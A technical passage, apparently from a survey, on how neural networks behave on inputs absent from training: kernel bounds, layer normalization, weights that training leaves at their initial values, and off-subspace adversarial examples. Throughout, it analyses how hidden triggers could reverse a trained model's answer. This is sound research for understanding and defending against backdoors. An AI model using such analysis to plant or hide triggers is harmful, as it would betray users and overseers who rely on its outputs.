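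The same idea applies to larger parts of an architecture. A graph neural network takes a graph of nodes and links as input and repeatedly combines information from neighboring nodes. Xu and colleagues propose that these networks extrapolate well when their architecture or input format already contains the nonlinear steps of the task, so that the trained parts only have to learn linear steps. They support this with a proof for a simplified case and experiments on finding the largest number of links at any node, computing shortest paths and predicting the motion of bodies under gravity. Networks designed this way predicted well on graphs with sizes, structures and link weights absent from training.

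In all these cases, which functions count as simple for a network away from its data depends on choices the designer made before training. A tanh network and a ReLU network can fit the same points equally well, but beyond those points the tanh network will level off while the ReLU network keeps rising. Someone who knew only that both prefer simple functions could not predict which one would level off.

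### Confidence far from the data

Xu and colleagues cite Hein and colleagues (2019), among others, for the fact that ReLU networks have finitely many linear regions. This has a consequence for classifiers that doesn't depend on infinite width or a particular training method. A classifier computes a score for each class and usually converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first score minus the second.

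Far out along a ray, both class scores change linearly with distance, so their difference s does too. If s starts at zero and rises by 0.1 per unit of distance, the probability of the higher-scoring class is 73% at distance 10, 99.3% at distance 50 and 99.995% at distance 100. Unless the two slopes are equal, the classifier's confidence approaches 100%. It predicts the class whose score has the larger slope, whether or not that class is correct, so high confidence on such an input is not evidence that the training data supported the answer.

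### What layer normalization changes

Designers often insert layer normalization between a network's layers. It subtracts the mean of a layer's unit values from each value, then divides by their standard deviation. If an input grows tenfold, the first layer's values grow about tenfold, and the division removes most of that growth before later layers receive it.

Ziomek and colleagues compare infinitely wide, fully connected networks with and without this operation. They prove that without it, networks with ReLU or similar activations have unbounded mean predictions for some finite training sets, meaning that |m(x)| exceeds any given number at some input x. Their proof uses training inputs at acute angles to one another. As a test input moves away from the origin in the direction of one of them, its kernel values with all the training inputs are positive and grow without limit. Unbounded predictions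 can be correct, as they are for a network that has learned y = x.

If the network has layer normalization anywhere, K(x,x) never exceeds some constant C for any input x. The mean prediction is then bounded for every training set whose kernel matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue.

Write k for the row K(x,X). An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality), and applying this after splitting the inverse table evenly between k and Y gives

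|m(x)| ≤ sqrt(k K(X,X)^(−1) kᵀ) · sqrt(Yᵀ K(X,X)^(−1) Y).

The first factor is at most √C. If we fit a Gaussian process (a standard statistical model of random functions) with the same kernel to the data, the variance that remains at x is K(x,x) − k K(X,X)^(−1) kᵀ. A variance cannot be negative, so the subtracted term is at most K(x,x), which is at most C.

For the second factor, multiplying by the inverse table enlarges a vector by at most 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the table's smallest eigenvalue. The squared length of Y is at most n times max|y|², where max|y| is the size of the largest label. Together these give

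|m(x)| ≤ max|y| · sqrt(Cn/λ_min).

The paper gives a different formula, sqrt(C·max|y|/λ_min) · n, which cannot be right in general. Doubling all the labels doubles the mean prediction but raises the printed bound only by a factor of √2. One counterexample is a network whose first linear layer feeds directly into a layer normalization. Ziomek and colleagues show that K(x,x) equals C at every input to such a network. With a single training example labeled 4, λ_min is also C, so the printed bound is 2, while the bound derived above is 4. The trained network outputs 4 at the training input, which exceeds the printed bound.

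The mistake matters little for the main conclusion. The mean prediction is still bounded, and the printed formula is valid whenever no label exceeds the number of training examples in absolute value, because it is then looser than the correct bound.

### How much the bound rules out

Both formulas allow very large outputs. The smallest eigenvalue of K(X,X) is at most the average of its diagonal entries K(x_i,x_i), which is at most C. So C/λ_min is at least 1, and the bound is at least √n times the largest label. With 10,000 examples labeled ±1, the bound is at least 100. No bound of this form can rule out a network that reverses its answer when a trigger appears, because the network only needs to output −1 instead of +1.

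Ziomek and colleagues describe their result as a certificate of safety for critical tasks. Their motivating example is a robot arm whose controller sets voltages from camera images and encounters pixels brighter than any in training. A limit on the output addresses the danger of extreme voltages if it is low enough, but it doesn't protect against harmful outputs of ordinary size, such as the wrong choice between two permitted actions.

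The bound also applies only to the average over initializations. An individual network can differ from that average by the part of f0 that training does not remove.

Their Proposition 3.4 shows that a low training loss cannot replace the assumptions about training. Suppose that a network without layer normalization fits the data and has unbounded outputs. One can insert a layer normalization with almost no effect by adding two units with huge constant values, one positive and one negative. These units dominate the standard deviation, so the normalization divides the other values by nearly the same number for every training input, and the next layer can undo this by multiplying by that number. The normalized network therefore still fits the data.

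Any fixed finite network of this kind has bounded outputs, because an input large enough to outweigh the two constants will still be normalized. But increasing the constants can make this bound arbitrarily large, so the proposition rules out a single bound for all networks that minimize the training loss. The bound on m(x) comes from random initialization and gradient descent, which make contrived solutions like these unlikely. It therefore does not automatically apply to a network that someone has deliberately modified after training.

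### Experiments with finite networks

To test their theory, Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on three one-input functions (a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola), using five random starts for each. Networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the training data, matching the linear extrapolation that Xu and colleagues found. Networks with at least one layer normalization, at any position, soon leveled off.

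Leveling off can make predictions worse. In the idealized fit to y = x², a network that stayed at 1 beyond the training range would be wrong by 99 at x = 10, compared with 81 for the straight line. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that continuing the linear trend is desirable for some datasets.

Layer normalization did help on two practical tasks. In the first, networks predicted a structural measurement of proteins from nine physical and chemical features. The training data contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, and the test proteins were larger. On new proteins within the training size range, all the networks did about equally well, with an R² between 0.58 and 0.60. On the larger proteins, R² was 0.50 with layer normalization and 0.31 without it, compared with 0.27 for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Networks without normalization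 made more extreme predictions.

The second task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph. The researchers trained the networks on images from four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels and tested them on the fifth. On the fifth group, networks with a layer normalization again did better than those without. On the other four, the two kinds of network performed similarly.

The protein test is close to the case of an out-of-range value, because surface area exceeded its training maximum. The photographs differ from the training images in many features at once, though each feature may still be within its training range. Neither test included an input pattern that shouldn't change the answer but might reverse it. Both measured average error, which can improve even if the network behaves badly on a few specific inputs.

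### Average error when the inputs shift

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) gives a formula for the average squared error, rather than a worst-case bound, when training and test inputs come from different distributions. The formula applies to any kernel, including the NTK.

They split the kernel into components φ_1, φ_2 and so on, which are uncorrelated over the training distribution and have an average square of 1 there. Each has a weight η that determines how readily the kernel learns it. After training on P examples, the average learned function contains the fraction

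Pη/(Pη + κ)

of each component of the target, where κ is a positive number that depends on the kernel, the amount of data and the regularization. If Pη is ten times κ, the function contains 91% of that component. For a component with a weight 100 times smaller, the figure is 9%. This is spectral bias in the form of an equation.

The test distribution affects the error through a table of averages of φ_i(x)φ_j(x) over test inputs, which Canatar and colleagues call the overlap matrix. The larger a mostly unlearned component is on the test inputs, the more error it causes. The general properties of kernels limit φ(x) only to sqrt(K(x,x)/η), so a component with η = 0.0001 could be as large as 100 times sqrt(K(x,x)) on inputs that training never contained. Since networks learn components with small η most slowly, the components they are slowest to learn can cause the most error away from the training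 data.

A shift can also reduce the error. Canatar and colleagues used 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines to search for test distributions that made the predicted error as low or as high as possible. Networks with 2,000 units per layer matched the predictions closely. These test distributions only changed how often each of the 1,000 images appeared, so no test input was off-support. The match supports the formula only for familiar inputs in new proportions.

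In other cases in the paper, the test inputs do extend beyond the training support. In linear regression, when some coordinates are always zero in training but vary in testing, the kernel can't learn their coefficients. The remaining error equals the test variance times the sum of the squared missing coefficients. In one example, the target depended on 60 coordinates, but only 30 or 40 of them varied in training. The error never fell to zero, however many training examples were used.

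For ReLU networks in the NTK limit, they also consider training inputs on a sphere of one radius and test inputs on a sphere of another. The squared error from components the network has not learned grows with the square of the ratio of the test radius to the training radius, so doubling the test radius quadruples this error. This results from the same scaling that produces straight lines.

When both the kernel and the target are linear, the same formula covers test inputs inside and outside the training range, so extrapolation poses no special difficulty as long as every coordinate the target uses varied in training. Extrapolation with nonlinear components takes much more data. In one case, the kernel is made of a limited number of cosine waves, and the target is a smooth periodic function of a single input. One training example per wave was enough when the training inputs covered the whole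 range evenly. When they covered only a narrow interval, the learned function could still match the target outside it, but this took 250 examples per wave according to the text, or about 100 according to a figure caption. Narrowing the interval brings some of the η values close to zero, which makes the corresponding components extremely hard to learn.

Here, restricting the frequencies nearly determines the function outside the support of the training data, because a sum of a few known waves cannot change in one region alone. But this kernel excludes all other waves, whereas the spectral bias of real networks is only a preference for low frequencies.

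Canatar and colleagues note that they derived their theory with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and that the theory describes neural networks only in the kernel regime.

### Networks that learn features, and triggers that are not far away

The assumption of a fixed kernel is a serious restriction. In the infinite-width limit, K is set before training, so training cannot make the network treat two inputs as more or less similar than it did at the start. In finite networks, training does change these similarities, which researchers call feature learning. The formula for a single small step still holds, but K is different at every step, and the final output at an unseen input depends on the whole history of K(x,X) during training. Experiments suggest that the outputs of finite networks still follow straight lines or level off far from their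 training data, but they don't give comparable support for using the fixed-kernel formula to predict a large model's answer on a particular input.

The theorem on linear extrapolation describes inputs whose norm grows without limit, but many triggers are no farther from the origin than the training data. Every string of 40 values of ±1 has norm √40, so flipping one frozen flag leaves the norm unchanged, and the cosine between the old and new inputs is 38/40, or 0.95. Language models are similar because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a user cannot multiply a token's vector by 100. Most language models also contain normalization layers, so the unbounded growth that Ziomek and colleagues prove for networks without these layers is not the main concern.

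For nearby inputs, the kernel still limits how fast the output can change. The difference between the outputs at x and x′ is at most the function's kernel norm times

sqrt(K(x,x) + K(x′,x′) − 2K(x,x′)).

For a kernel K, a function's outputs on x and x′ can differ by at most the function's norm times √(K(x,x) + K(x′,x′) − 2K(x,x′)). With the linear kernel K(x,x′) = x·x′/40 on strings of 40 bits, each +1 or −1, flipping one bit makes this square root √0.1, or about 0.32. The function that copies that bit has norm √40, or about 6.3. The product is exactly 2, which is the size of the change from +1 to −1. A function can therefore rely entirely on one bit and stay within the bound, even though the two inputs are very similar under the kernel. Whether training would produce such a function depends on which coordinates varied in the training data and has little to do with distance from the data.

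## Proofs about directions in which the training data never vary

When an input coordinate is the same in every training example, we can work out exactly which part of a network's weights training does not change. This holds for networks of any width.

### Weights that training does not move

Each unit in a fully connected first layer computes w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the unit's weight vector and b is a constant. Engineers call b the unit's bias, which has nothing to do with simplicity bias. Let X_j be the jth training input, and let δ_j be the rate at which the loss rises when the unit's sum rises on that input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

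δ_1X_1 + δ_2X_2 + … + δ_nX_n,

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Now take a direction v perpendicular to all of them. The inner product of v with the gradient is zero, so a gradient step doesn't change v·w, and v·w still has its initial value when training ends. The labels, the loss function and the later layers affect only the numbers δ_j, so this is true whatever they are.

If a coordinate is 0 in every training input, the first-layer weights on it keep their random initial values. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) proves this for ReLU networks of any depth. If the coordinate becomes 1 after training, the sum in each first-layer unit shifts by that unit's initial weight on the coordinate, and the trained later layers turn these shifts into a change in the output. The paper adds that the later layers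 cannot learn to cancel the shifts, because the shifts never occur in training.

The result holds exactly for plain gradient descent, whether each step uses all the data or a random batch. Adam, a popular variant that rescales the step for each weight separately, also leaves the weights on an input coordinate unchanged if that coordinate is always zero, but it can change other weight components perpendicular to the data. For example, if all the inputs are multiples of (2, 1), the gradient is too, but Adam's first step is the same size in both coordinates, so it has a component perpendicular to the inputs.

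Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so any component that the gradient never rebuilds decays exponentially toward zero. *Subspace Networks* (2025) derives the same decay for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is commonly used to train large models. Starting from small weights has a similar effect, because the leftover response is small from the beginning. *Compressible Dynamics in Deep Overparameterized Low-Rank Learning & Adaptation* (2024) finds both effects in deep linear models, where learning takes place within a small subspace of each weight matrix. The rest of the matrix stays near zero if it starts there, or decays to zero under weight decay.

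Many architectures share weights between features, so a frozen coordinate may have no weights of its own. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers that first pass each bit through an encoding layer. If all positions share such a layer, training on the other positions still affects how it encodes the value that the frozen position never takes, and only the combination of that value and that position is new. If a language model uses the same token vectors for its input and for computing output probabilities, training changes even the vectors of tokens that never occur.

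### A feature frozen at 1

If a coordinate x_k equals +1 throughout training, the gradients for a unit's weight on x_k and for the unit's constant b both equal the sum of the δ_j. Abbe and colleagues point out that the weight and the constant therefore receive identical updates, so their difference never changes.

Suppose a single-layer model computes f = b + w·x_k, and that in training x_k is always 1 and the label is always c. Training adds the same amount to b and w until b + w = c, so b − w keeps its initial value, b0 − w0. The model outputs b − w when x_k = −1, so its prediction there doesn't depend on c. For example, if both parameters start at zero and c = 4, they both end at 2, and the model outputs 4 when x_k = 1 and 0 when x_k = −1.

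An output of 0 is halfway between two natural continuations, 4 from a model that ignores x_k and −4 from one that computes 4x_k. The first is the min-degree interpolator, since a constant has degree 0.

Nothing in the data favors 0, and recoding the same feature changes the model's prediction. If the seen value is still coded as 1 but the unseen one is coded as 0, b and w again start at zero and end at 2, and the model outputs 2 on the unseen value. If the seen value is coded as 0 and the unseen one as 1, b ends at 4, w stays at zero, and the model outputs 4 on the unseen value.

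When several features are frozen, training divides the constant part of the output among more parameters. Suppose nine features equal +1 throughout training and every parameter starts at zero. The constant b and the nine weights then end at 0.4 each. Changing one feature to −1 lowers the output only from 4 to 3.2, but changing all nine nearly reverses it, to 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2.

In a deeper network, the same cancellation happens in every first-layer unit. During training, the unit's effective constant is b + w_k, where w_k is its weight on the frozen feature. When the feature flips, the constant becomes b − w_k, the value it would have had before any training. The unit loses the constant it learned, but the later layers keep the weights they learned with that constant in place.

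### Why some deep linear networks nearly ignore the feature

A deep linear network has several layers but no activation functions, so it can compute only linear functions of its input, but its layers still affect how it learns. In a network with a constant in every layer, the last constant adds directly to the output, while the frozen feature's contribution passes through all the later weights. If those weights start out small, the gradients for the frozen feature's weights do too, and the last constant can fit most of the target before these gradients grow.

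Take the smallest example, f = b + uv·x_k, with target 4 and x_k = +1 in training. Let b start at 0 and let u and v both start at α. With very small steps, b grows at a rate equal to the remaining error, while u and v each grow at that rate times their own size. So u and v have grown by a factor of e^b at any time, and training ends when

b + α²e^(2b) = 4.

| Starting value α | Final b | Final uv | Output at x_k = −1 |
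|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 3.80 | 0.20 | 3.60 |
| 0.001 | 3.997 | 0.003 | 3.994 |

The output at the unseen input x_k = −1 approaches 4 as α shrinks, so the network comes close to the min-degree interpolator. Abbe and colleagues call the remaining dependence on x_k "leakage". How small α must be depends on the target. With a target of 8 and α = 0.01, the output at x_k = −1 is only 2.3.

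Abbe and colleagues prove a general version for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own chain of weights, one per layer, and a single constant is added at the end. They assume a linear target, at least two layers, and training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If all parameters start at random values between −α and α, a small enough α ensures that the training loss goes to zero and the coefficient of the frozen feature ends below any tolerance chosen in advance.

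The second theorem covers fully connected linear networks with two layers of weights and squared loss. The proof merges the frozen feature's weights with the first layer's constants, since the two receive the same updates. The merged constants have twice the learning rate of an ordinary parameter. Training then has three phases. In the first, the last layer's constant fits the target's constant part. In the second, the weights fit the target's dependence on the other coordinates. In the third, little changes. The contribution of the merged constants vanishes as the initialization scale goes to zero.

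This theorem requires that the target depend on at least one coordinate that varies. It also requires that the second layer's initial squared norm exceed the sum of the first layer's squared norm and half the squared norm of the merged constants. Common initialization schemes don't satisfy this second condition. With m hidden units and d inputs, they typically give each first-layer weight a variance of about 1/d and each second-layer weight a variance of about 1/m, so the squared norm is about m for the first layer and about 1 for the second. Abbe and colleagues say they need the condition only for the second phase of the proof. They offer a conjecture for deeper fully connected networks, with supporting experiments.

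If the target contains a term a·x_k and x_k is always +1 in training, the network learns +a as part of its constant term. The correct contribution at x_k = −1 is −a, so the network is off by 2a there. Abbe and colleagues conclude that the mean squared error on the unseen half of the inputs is 4a², apart from a small leakage term.

### Small changes that flip a trained classifier

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that leftover initial weights can make a classifier easy to fool, so they may matter for triggers. The training inputs have d coordinates but lie in a subspace through the origin, leaving ℓ directions perpendicular to it. The network has m ReLU units and no bias terms. Training changes only the first layer, and the second layer's weights stay at ±1/√m.

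They first bound how steeply the output changes as the input leaves the subspace. Let k be the number of units that are active at a given input. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the part of the output's gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least

sqrt(kℓ/(2md)).

If half the units are active and half the directions are missing from the data, this is about 0.35. More training examples in the same subspace could reduce it only by changing which units are active.

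This slope comes from many small random weights, so a single new feature usually changes the output very little. With 10,000 input coordinates and half the units active, changing one feature that was always zero in training to 1 typically changes the output by about 0.007. If 5,000 features were always zero, a change of the same Euclidean length, spread across all of them in the proportions that most affect the output, would change it by about 0.5. An attacker who can adjust thousands of unused features can therefore change the output much more than one unfamiliar feature that appears by chance.

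A steep slope at one point doesn't prove that the answer will flip, because other units may switch on or off along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct the change explicitly. They add up the untrained parts of the weight vectors of all units with negative output weights and subtract those of the units with positive output weights. Moving an input in this direction raises the sums in the negative units and lowers them in the positive ones. The same direction, or its reverse, flips the label of any input in the subspace for which enough units of the right sign are active, though the length of the step differs between inputs.

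The step has length at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · sqrt(d/ℓ),

where N(x) is the network's output and k′ is the number of active units that push toward the other label. The proof needs ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which is a severe condition. A network with 100 hidden units and 100,000 inputs would need about 65,700 missing directions. If a quarter of its units counted toward k′ and its output were 1, the bound on the step would be about 56, compared with an input length of about 316 if each coordinate has size 1. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

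Fitting the training data leaves the weights in the missing directions at their initial values, so both proposed remedies make those weights smaller. The first is to initialize the weights with standard deviation 1/(d√2) instead of the usual 1/√d, which keeps the perpendicular gradient to at most 1/√d with high probability. The second is weight decay, which at strength λ and step size η multiplies the weights in the missing directions by (1 − ηλ)^T over T steps. With ηλ = 0.0001 and input dimension d = 784, weight decay takes about 37,000 steps to reach the same bound.

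They also trained three-layer networks on handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions, and attacked 200 randomly chosen points. When they divided the first layer's initial weights by a larger factor, attacks outside the data subspace needed larger changes to succeed. This made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace, where training had shaped the weights. So, at least in this experiment, the effect was not limited to two-layer networks.

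### Directions in which the data vary a little

Real images don't lie exactly in a subspace. Melamed et al. report that 153 of the 784 directions in the digit images account for 95% of the variance, so the images still vary a little in the other 631. He et al. study what happens when inputs have a standard deviation of σ in directions that should not affect the answer.

In linear regression, the weight on a direction has a definite best value whenever the training data's standard deviation along that direction, σ, is above zero. But the weight's gradient is proportional to σ², so training time grows like 1/σ². At σ = 0.01, the weight takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as at σ = 1. Stopping training when the loss looks low may therefore leave the weight close to its initial value.

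The best value of the weight need not be small either. With N examples, it can be as large as C/(σ√N), where C depends on the target and the data distribution. The weight comes from chance correlations between the noise and the part of the target that a linear model cannot fit. With σ = 0.01, the limit is C for 10,000 examples and C/10 for a million.

ReLU networks needed even more data. In the experiments of He and colleagues, the squared change in the output fell like N^(−β), with β between 0.33 and 0.46, whereas the linear theory gives β = 1. At β = 0.4, cutting the squared change tenfold takes about 300 times as many examples, instead of ten times as many. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) connects slow learning in low-variance directions to adversarial examples. If a classifier needs these directions to separate its classes, its boundary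 would be robust when fully trained, but the boundary that training reaches in practice is not robust.

With enough examples, noise still helps, because labels that stay the same while the noise varies show that the direction should be ignored.

Depth also matters when σ is exactly 0. The first-layer weights for a missing direction stay fixed, but training changes the later layers that multiply them. He and colleagues prove that in deep linear networks without constants, the response in a missing direction can shrink or grow during training, depending on the initial weights. When this response is much smaller than the weight on a direction the network is learning, their equations imply that it grows roughly as that weight to the power (L − 1)/L, where L is the number of layers. With two layers, the response grows tenfold when that weight grows a hundredfold.

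In experiments on ReLU networks, weight decay reduced the change in output outside the data subspace, but stronger decay raised both the training and the test loss. Using weight decay to suppress these changes may therefore make a network less accurate.

### When the data lie on a curved surface

The orthogonal argument needs a direction that is perpendicular to every training input, and curved data may not leave one. Points on a circle around the origin lie on a one-dimensional curve but span the whole plane. The direction off the circle is horizontal at (1, 0) and vertical at (0, 1), so training moves the weights along both directions. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when small changes off a curved surface can flip the label.

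*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) tested whether data on a curved surface constrain the parameters that data on a flat surface leave free. Its measure, the local learning coefficient, is roughly the number of parameters the data constrain, with each ordinary parameter counting one half. On three curved four-dimensional surfaces in a five-dimensional space, the coefficient was between 11.9 and 12.1, close to the 12.0 for data that filled the space. On a flat four-dimensional surface it was 9.9, a drop of 2.1 where the theory predicted 2.0. This supports the view that parameters are left free because the surface is flat, but the coefficient doesn't measure the network's outputs off the surface.

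Constraining the parameters does not necessarily make those outputs safe. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, 2021) proposes that the boundary between classes first moves close to the surface containing the images, then develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. If so, a small step off the surface can cross the boundary even when every weight has changed from its initial value. The paper supports this conceptual model with experiments but does not prove which networks behave this way.

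Adding noise perpendicular to the data surface teaches a network to give each nearby point the label of the closest point on the surface. He et al. also note that if the surface is curved and the noise is too large, inputs from different parts of the surface can end up in the same place with conflicting labels.

### Initialization, regularization or simplicity

Training networks from different random initializations is one way to tell a simplicity bias from an effect of initialization. A simplicity bias should lead the networks toward functions that are simple in the same way. Plain gradient descent doesn't do this for a feature that is always zero in training, since each network keeps its own random response to that feature. Small initial weights make these responses small, but the designer chose those weights, and training does not push them toward zero.

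Weight decay penalizes parameter norm, a common measure of simplicity, and makes networks that start from different weights more alike. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found this effect in one-layer transformers trained to classify sequences of symbols. On inputs outside the training distribution, 18 of 30 models trained without weight decay followed a rule based on the first symbol, while all the models trained with it followed a rule based on equal counts.

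The theorems about deep linear networks most plausibly describe a simplicity bias toward low degree. The loss does not penalize use of the frozen feature, yet networks trained from almost any sufficiently small random initialization learn to nearly ignore it. The result depends on the architecture, because a single-layer model trained on the same data splits the constant equally between b and w.

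A preference for small parameter norm can also conflict with a preference for low degree. In the two-layer example f = b + uv·x_k with target 4, gradient flow from very small weights gives b close to 4 and uv close to 0. But b² + u² + v² is smallest at b = 1 and uv = 3, where it totals 7, compared with 16 at b = 4 and uv = 0. If weight decay applies only to u and v, as when engineers exempt constants from it, the penalty is smallest at b = 4 and uv = 0. If weak decay applies to all three parameters for long enough, a model that nearly ignores the flag becomes one whose output falls from about 4 to about −2 when the flag flips. The training loss hardly changes in the process.

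## Boolean experiments that withhold part of the input space

The theorems about linear networks cover a single frozen coordinate and a target that adds up one contribution from each coordinate. Experiments can also use targets that multiply coordinates together, and can withhold any set of inputs to see how a network extends the target to them. Short strings of ±1 values are convenient because there are few of them. With 15 bits there are only 32,768 strings, so researchers can train on every string outside the withheld set, then run the network on all of them and record the complete function it computes. Abbe and colleagues call this setting "generalization on the unseen" and published their results in 2023, with an extended version in 2024.

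### The lowest-degree continuation

The min-degree interpolator is the function with the lowest degree profile among all those that fit the training data. A degree profile lists the sum of a function's squared coefficients at each degree, and profiles are compared from the highest degree down. Several interpolators can share the lowest degree. For example, if x1 and x2 are always equal in training and the target is x1 + x2, both 2x1 and x1 + x2 fit and have degree 1, but their squared coefficients sum to 4 and 2, so x1 + x2 has the lower profile. Only one interpolator can have the lowest profile. If two different interpolators tied, their average would also fit the data, and it would have a smaller sum of squares than either at the highest degree where they differ, so its profile would be lower.

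Now take the three-voter majority, (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, and suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. Adding any multiple of (1 − x1)(1 − x2) leaves the fit unchanged. Abbe and colleagues add (1 − x1)(1 − x2)x3/2, which cancels the triple product and leaves

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2.

This is the min-degree interpolator, with degree 2 instead of 3. When voters 1 and 2 do both vote −1, the majority is −1 whatever voter 3 does, but the formula reduces to 2x3 − 1. It gives −3 if voter 3 also votes −1, and +1, the wrong winner, if voter 3 votes +1.

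The min-degree interpolator behaves better on long triggers. Abbe and colleagues show that if training omits exactly one pattern of k bits, we can find the min-degree interpolator by rewriting only the products in the target that contain all k bits. A target with no such product is its own min-degree interpolator. For example, if the target is the majority of three bits, the interpolator still computes that majority when an untrained 20-bit trigger appears. Such a trigger barely affects average sensitivity, as shown earlier. A network that always learned the min-degree interpolator would therefore be safe from most long triggers, provided that the target is the behavior we want.

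### Why random features favor low degrees

Abbe and colleagues prove that a random features model does learn it. This model is a network with one hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights. Each hidden unit computes σ(w·x + b), where σ is the activation function and the entries of w and b are random numbers with variance 1/d, for d input bits. If the output weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error finds the ones with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data. Functions that the random units express strongly need only small output weights, so the model is biased toward them.

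A simplified calculation shows the effect. Each unit has a constant part of size about 1, but its dependence on any one bit has size about 1/√d. Suppose that the model has only these two features and x_k is frozen at 1:

f = u + v·x_k/√d.

The model fits a constant target c when u + v/√d = c. Under this constraint, u² + v² is smallest when v = u/√d, so u = cd/(d + 1) and the coefficient of x_k is c/(d + 1). With d = 15, the frozen bit contributes 1/16 of the target. For a target of 4, flipping the bit lowers the output only from 4 to 3.5. In the single-layer model of the previous section, where the constant and the bit had the same scale, the output fell to 0.

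With j frozen bits, the same calculation gives each a 1/(d + j) share of the target. If five of the 15 input bits are frozen, together they account for a quarter of the target, and flipping all five halves the output. The bias toward ignoring frozen bits is therefore strong only when they are a small fraction of the input.

A product of k bits depends on k small weights, so its scale is about d^(−k/2), and each unit of squared coefficient on it adds about d^k to the penalty. As d grows, even a small squared coefficient at a high degree eventually adds more than any fixed amount at lower degrees. Minimizing the total penalty then amounts to comparing degree profiles starting from the highest degree.

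The theorem makes this exact, under several conditions:

- The target and the withheld pattern depend on at most P bits, and P stays fixed while d grows.
- Training covers every string outside the withheld set.
- The activation function expresses every product of up to P bits strongly enough, with an average squared coefficient of order d^(−k) for a product of k bits. Polynomials such as (1 + z)^P qualify.
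- The number of hidden units goes to infinity first, and then d does.

The learned function then converges to the min-degree interpolator. It doesn't depend on bits outside the relevant set P, because averaging over those bits preserves the fit and lowers the quantity being minimized.

ReLU does not meet the theorem's condition on activation functions, because it expresses products of three bits about as weakly as products of four. Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the target x0x1x2 + x0x3x4x5 and x0 frozen at 1. With the activation (1 + z)^6, the model learned the min-degree interpolator, x1x2 + x3x4x5. With ReLU, it learned x1x2 but split the other term equally between x3x4x5 and x0x3x4x5. These two halves cancel when x0 = −1, leaving only x1x2. The activation z² also fails the condition, because it gives single bits no advantage over products of two.

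### What networks learned on 15 bits

Abbe and colleagues also trained networks that the theorem doesn't cover. One was an encoder transformer with 12 layers, in which every input position can draw information from every other. They chose three targets for which the min-degree interpolator is badly wrong on the withheld inputs:

| Target | Withheld inputs | Correct output there | Min-degree output there |
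|---|---|---|---|
| x0x1 − 1.25x1x2 + 1.5x2x0 | x0x1x2 = −1 | y | −y |
| x0x1 | x0 = x1 = −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Sum of all 15 products of three neighboring bits, arranged in a circle | x0 = x1 = x2 = −1 | y | y + 8 |

Here y is the target's output on a given string. No single bit is frozen in any of these cases. In the first, any two of the bits x0, x1 and x2 take every combination of values during training, but the product of all three is always +1. The network can therefore use x2 in place of x0x1, which reverses the sign of every term on the withheld half of the input space.

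The transformers, averaged over ten runs, came very close to the min-degree interpolator on all three targets, and so did random features models. On the third target, the transformers' mean squared error was 8.14. An exact min-degree interpolator would be off by 8 on one-eighth of all strings, for a mean squared error of 64/8, or 8. So here the theory predicted the size of the error as well as its existence.

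Other networks leaked more. The researchers tested an ordinary multilayer network with four hidden layers and a very wide two-layer network in the "mean-field" parametrization, which lets the hidden units change substantially during training. Both learned a mixture of the target and the min-degree interpolator. For the target x0x1, we can write the mixture as

αx0x1 + (1 − α)(x0 + x1 − 1),

where α is the leakage. At the withheld pair, this equals 4α − 3, so the sign is wrong unless α exceeds 3/4. In the multilayer network, leakage rose with the learning rate but stayed below 1/2 at every rate that allowed training to succeed. A leaky network of this sort still gives the wrong sign, with a smaller error.

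The idealized values above give α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)² for a random features model on this target, or about 0.12 at 15 bits and 0.05 at 40. When Abbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 bits, leakage did fall in the random features model. It stayed about the same in the transformer and the two other networks, which can learn during training which bits matter.

The three-voter majority experiment also used 40 bits and withheld the case where voters 1 and 2 both vote −1. The random features model learned the min-degree interpolator, the transformer learned it with slight leakage, and the other two networks leaked considerably more. None of the four models recovered the majority rule, even though it treats all three voters alike and the min-degree interpolator doesn't.

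A designer who knows that the target has a symmetry can add it to the training objective. For the sum of neighboring products, the researchers penalized the transformer when shuffling the bits of a random string changed its output, and the transformer's error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The random strings come from the whole input space, including the withheld part, so the penalty provides information about unseen inputs that the labeled data do not. The penalty matched this target imperfectly, because the target stays the same under rotations of the circle but not under every shuffle.

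### Inputs with more than two values

Many real features have more than two values. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* extends the analysis to such features and finds that the preference for low degree often fails. The simplest case is a random features model with activation (1 + z)², a target that always equals 1, and a coordinate x1 frozen at 1. If the other coordinates take at least three values each, the model converges to

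3/5 + (2/5)x1

as the number of units and then the number of inputs go to infinity. With values coded as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, changing x1 to −2 makes the output −1/5. In the ±1 calculation, the frozen bit's share was 1/(d + 1), so extra inputs made it vanish. Here extra inputs don't help.

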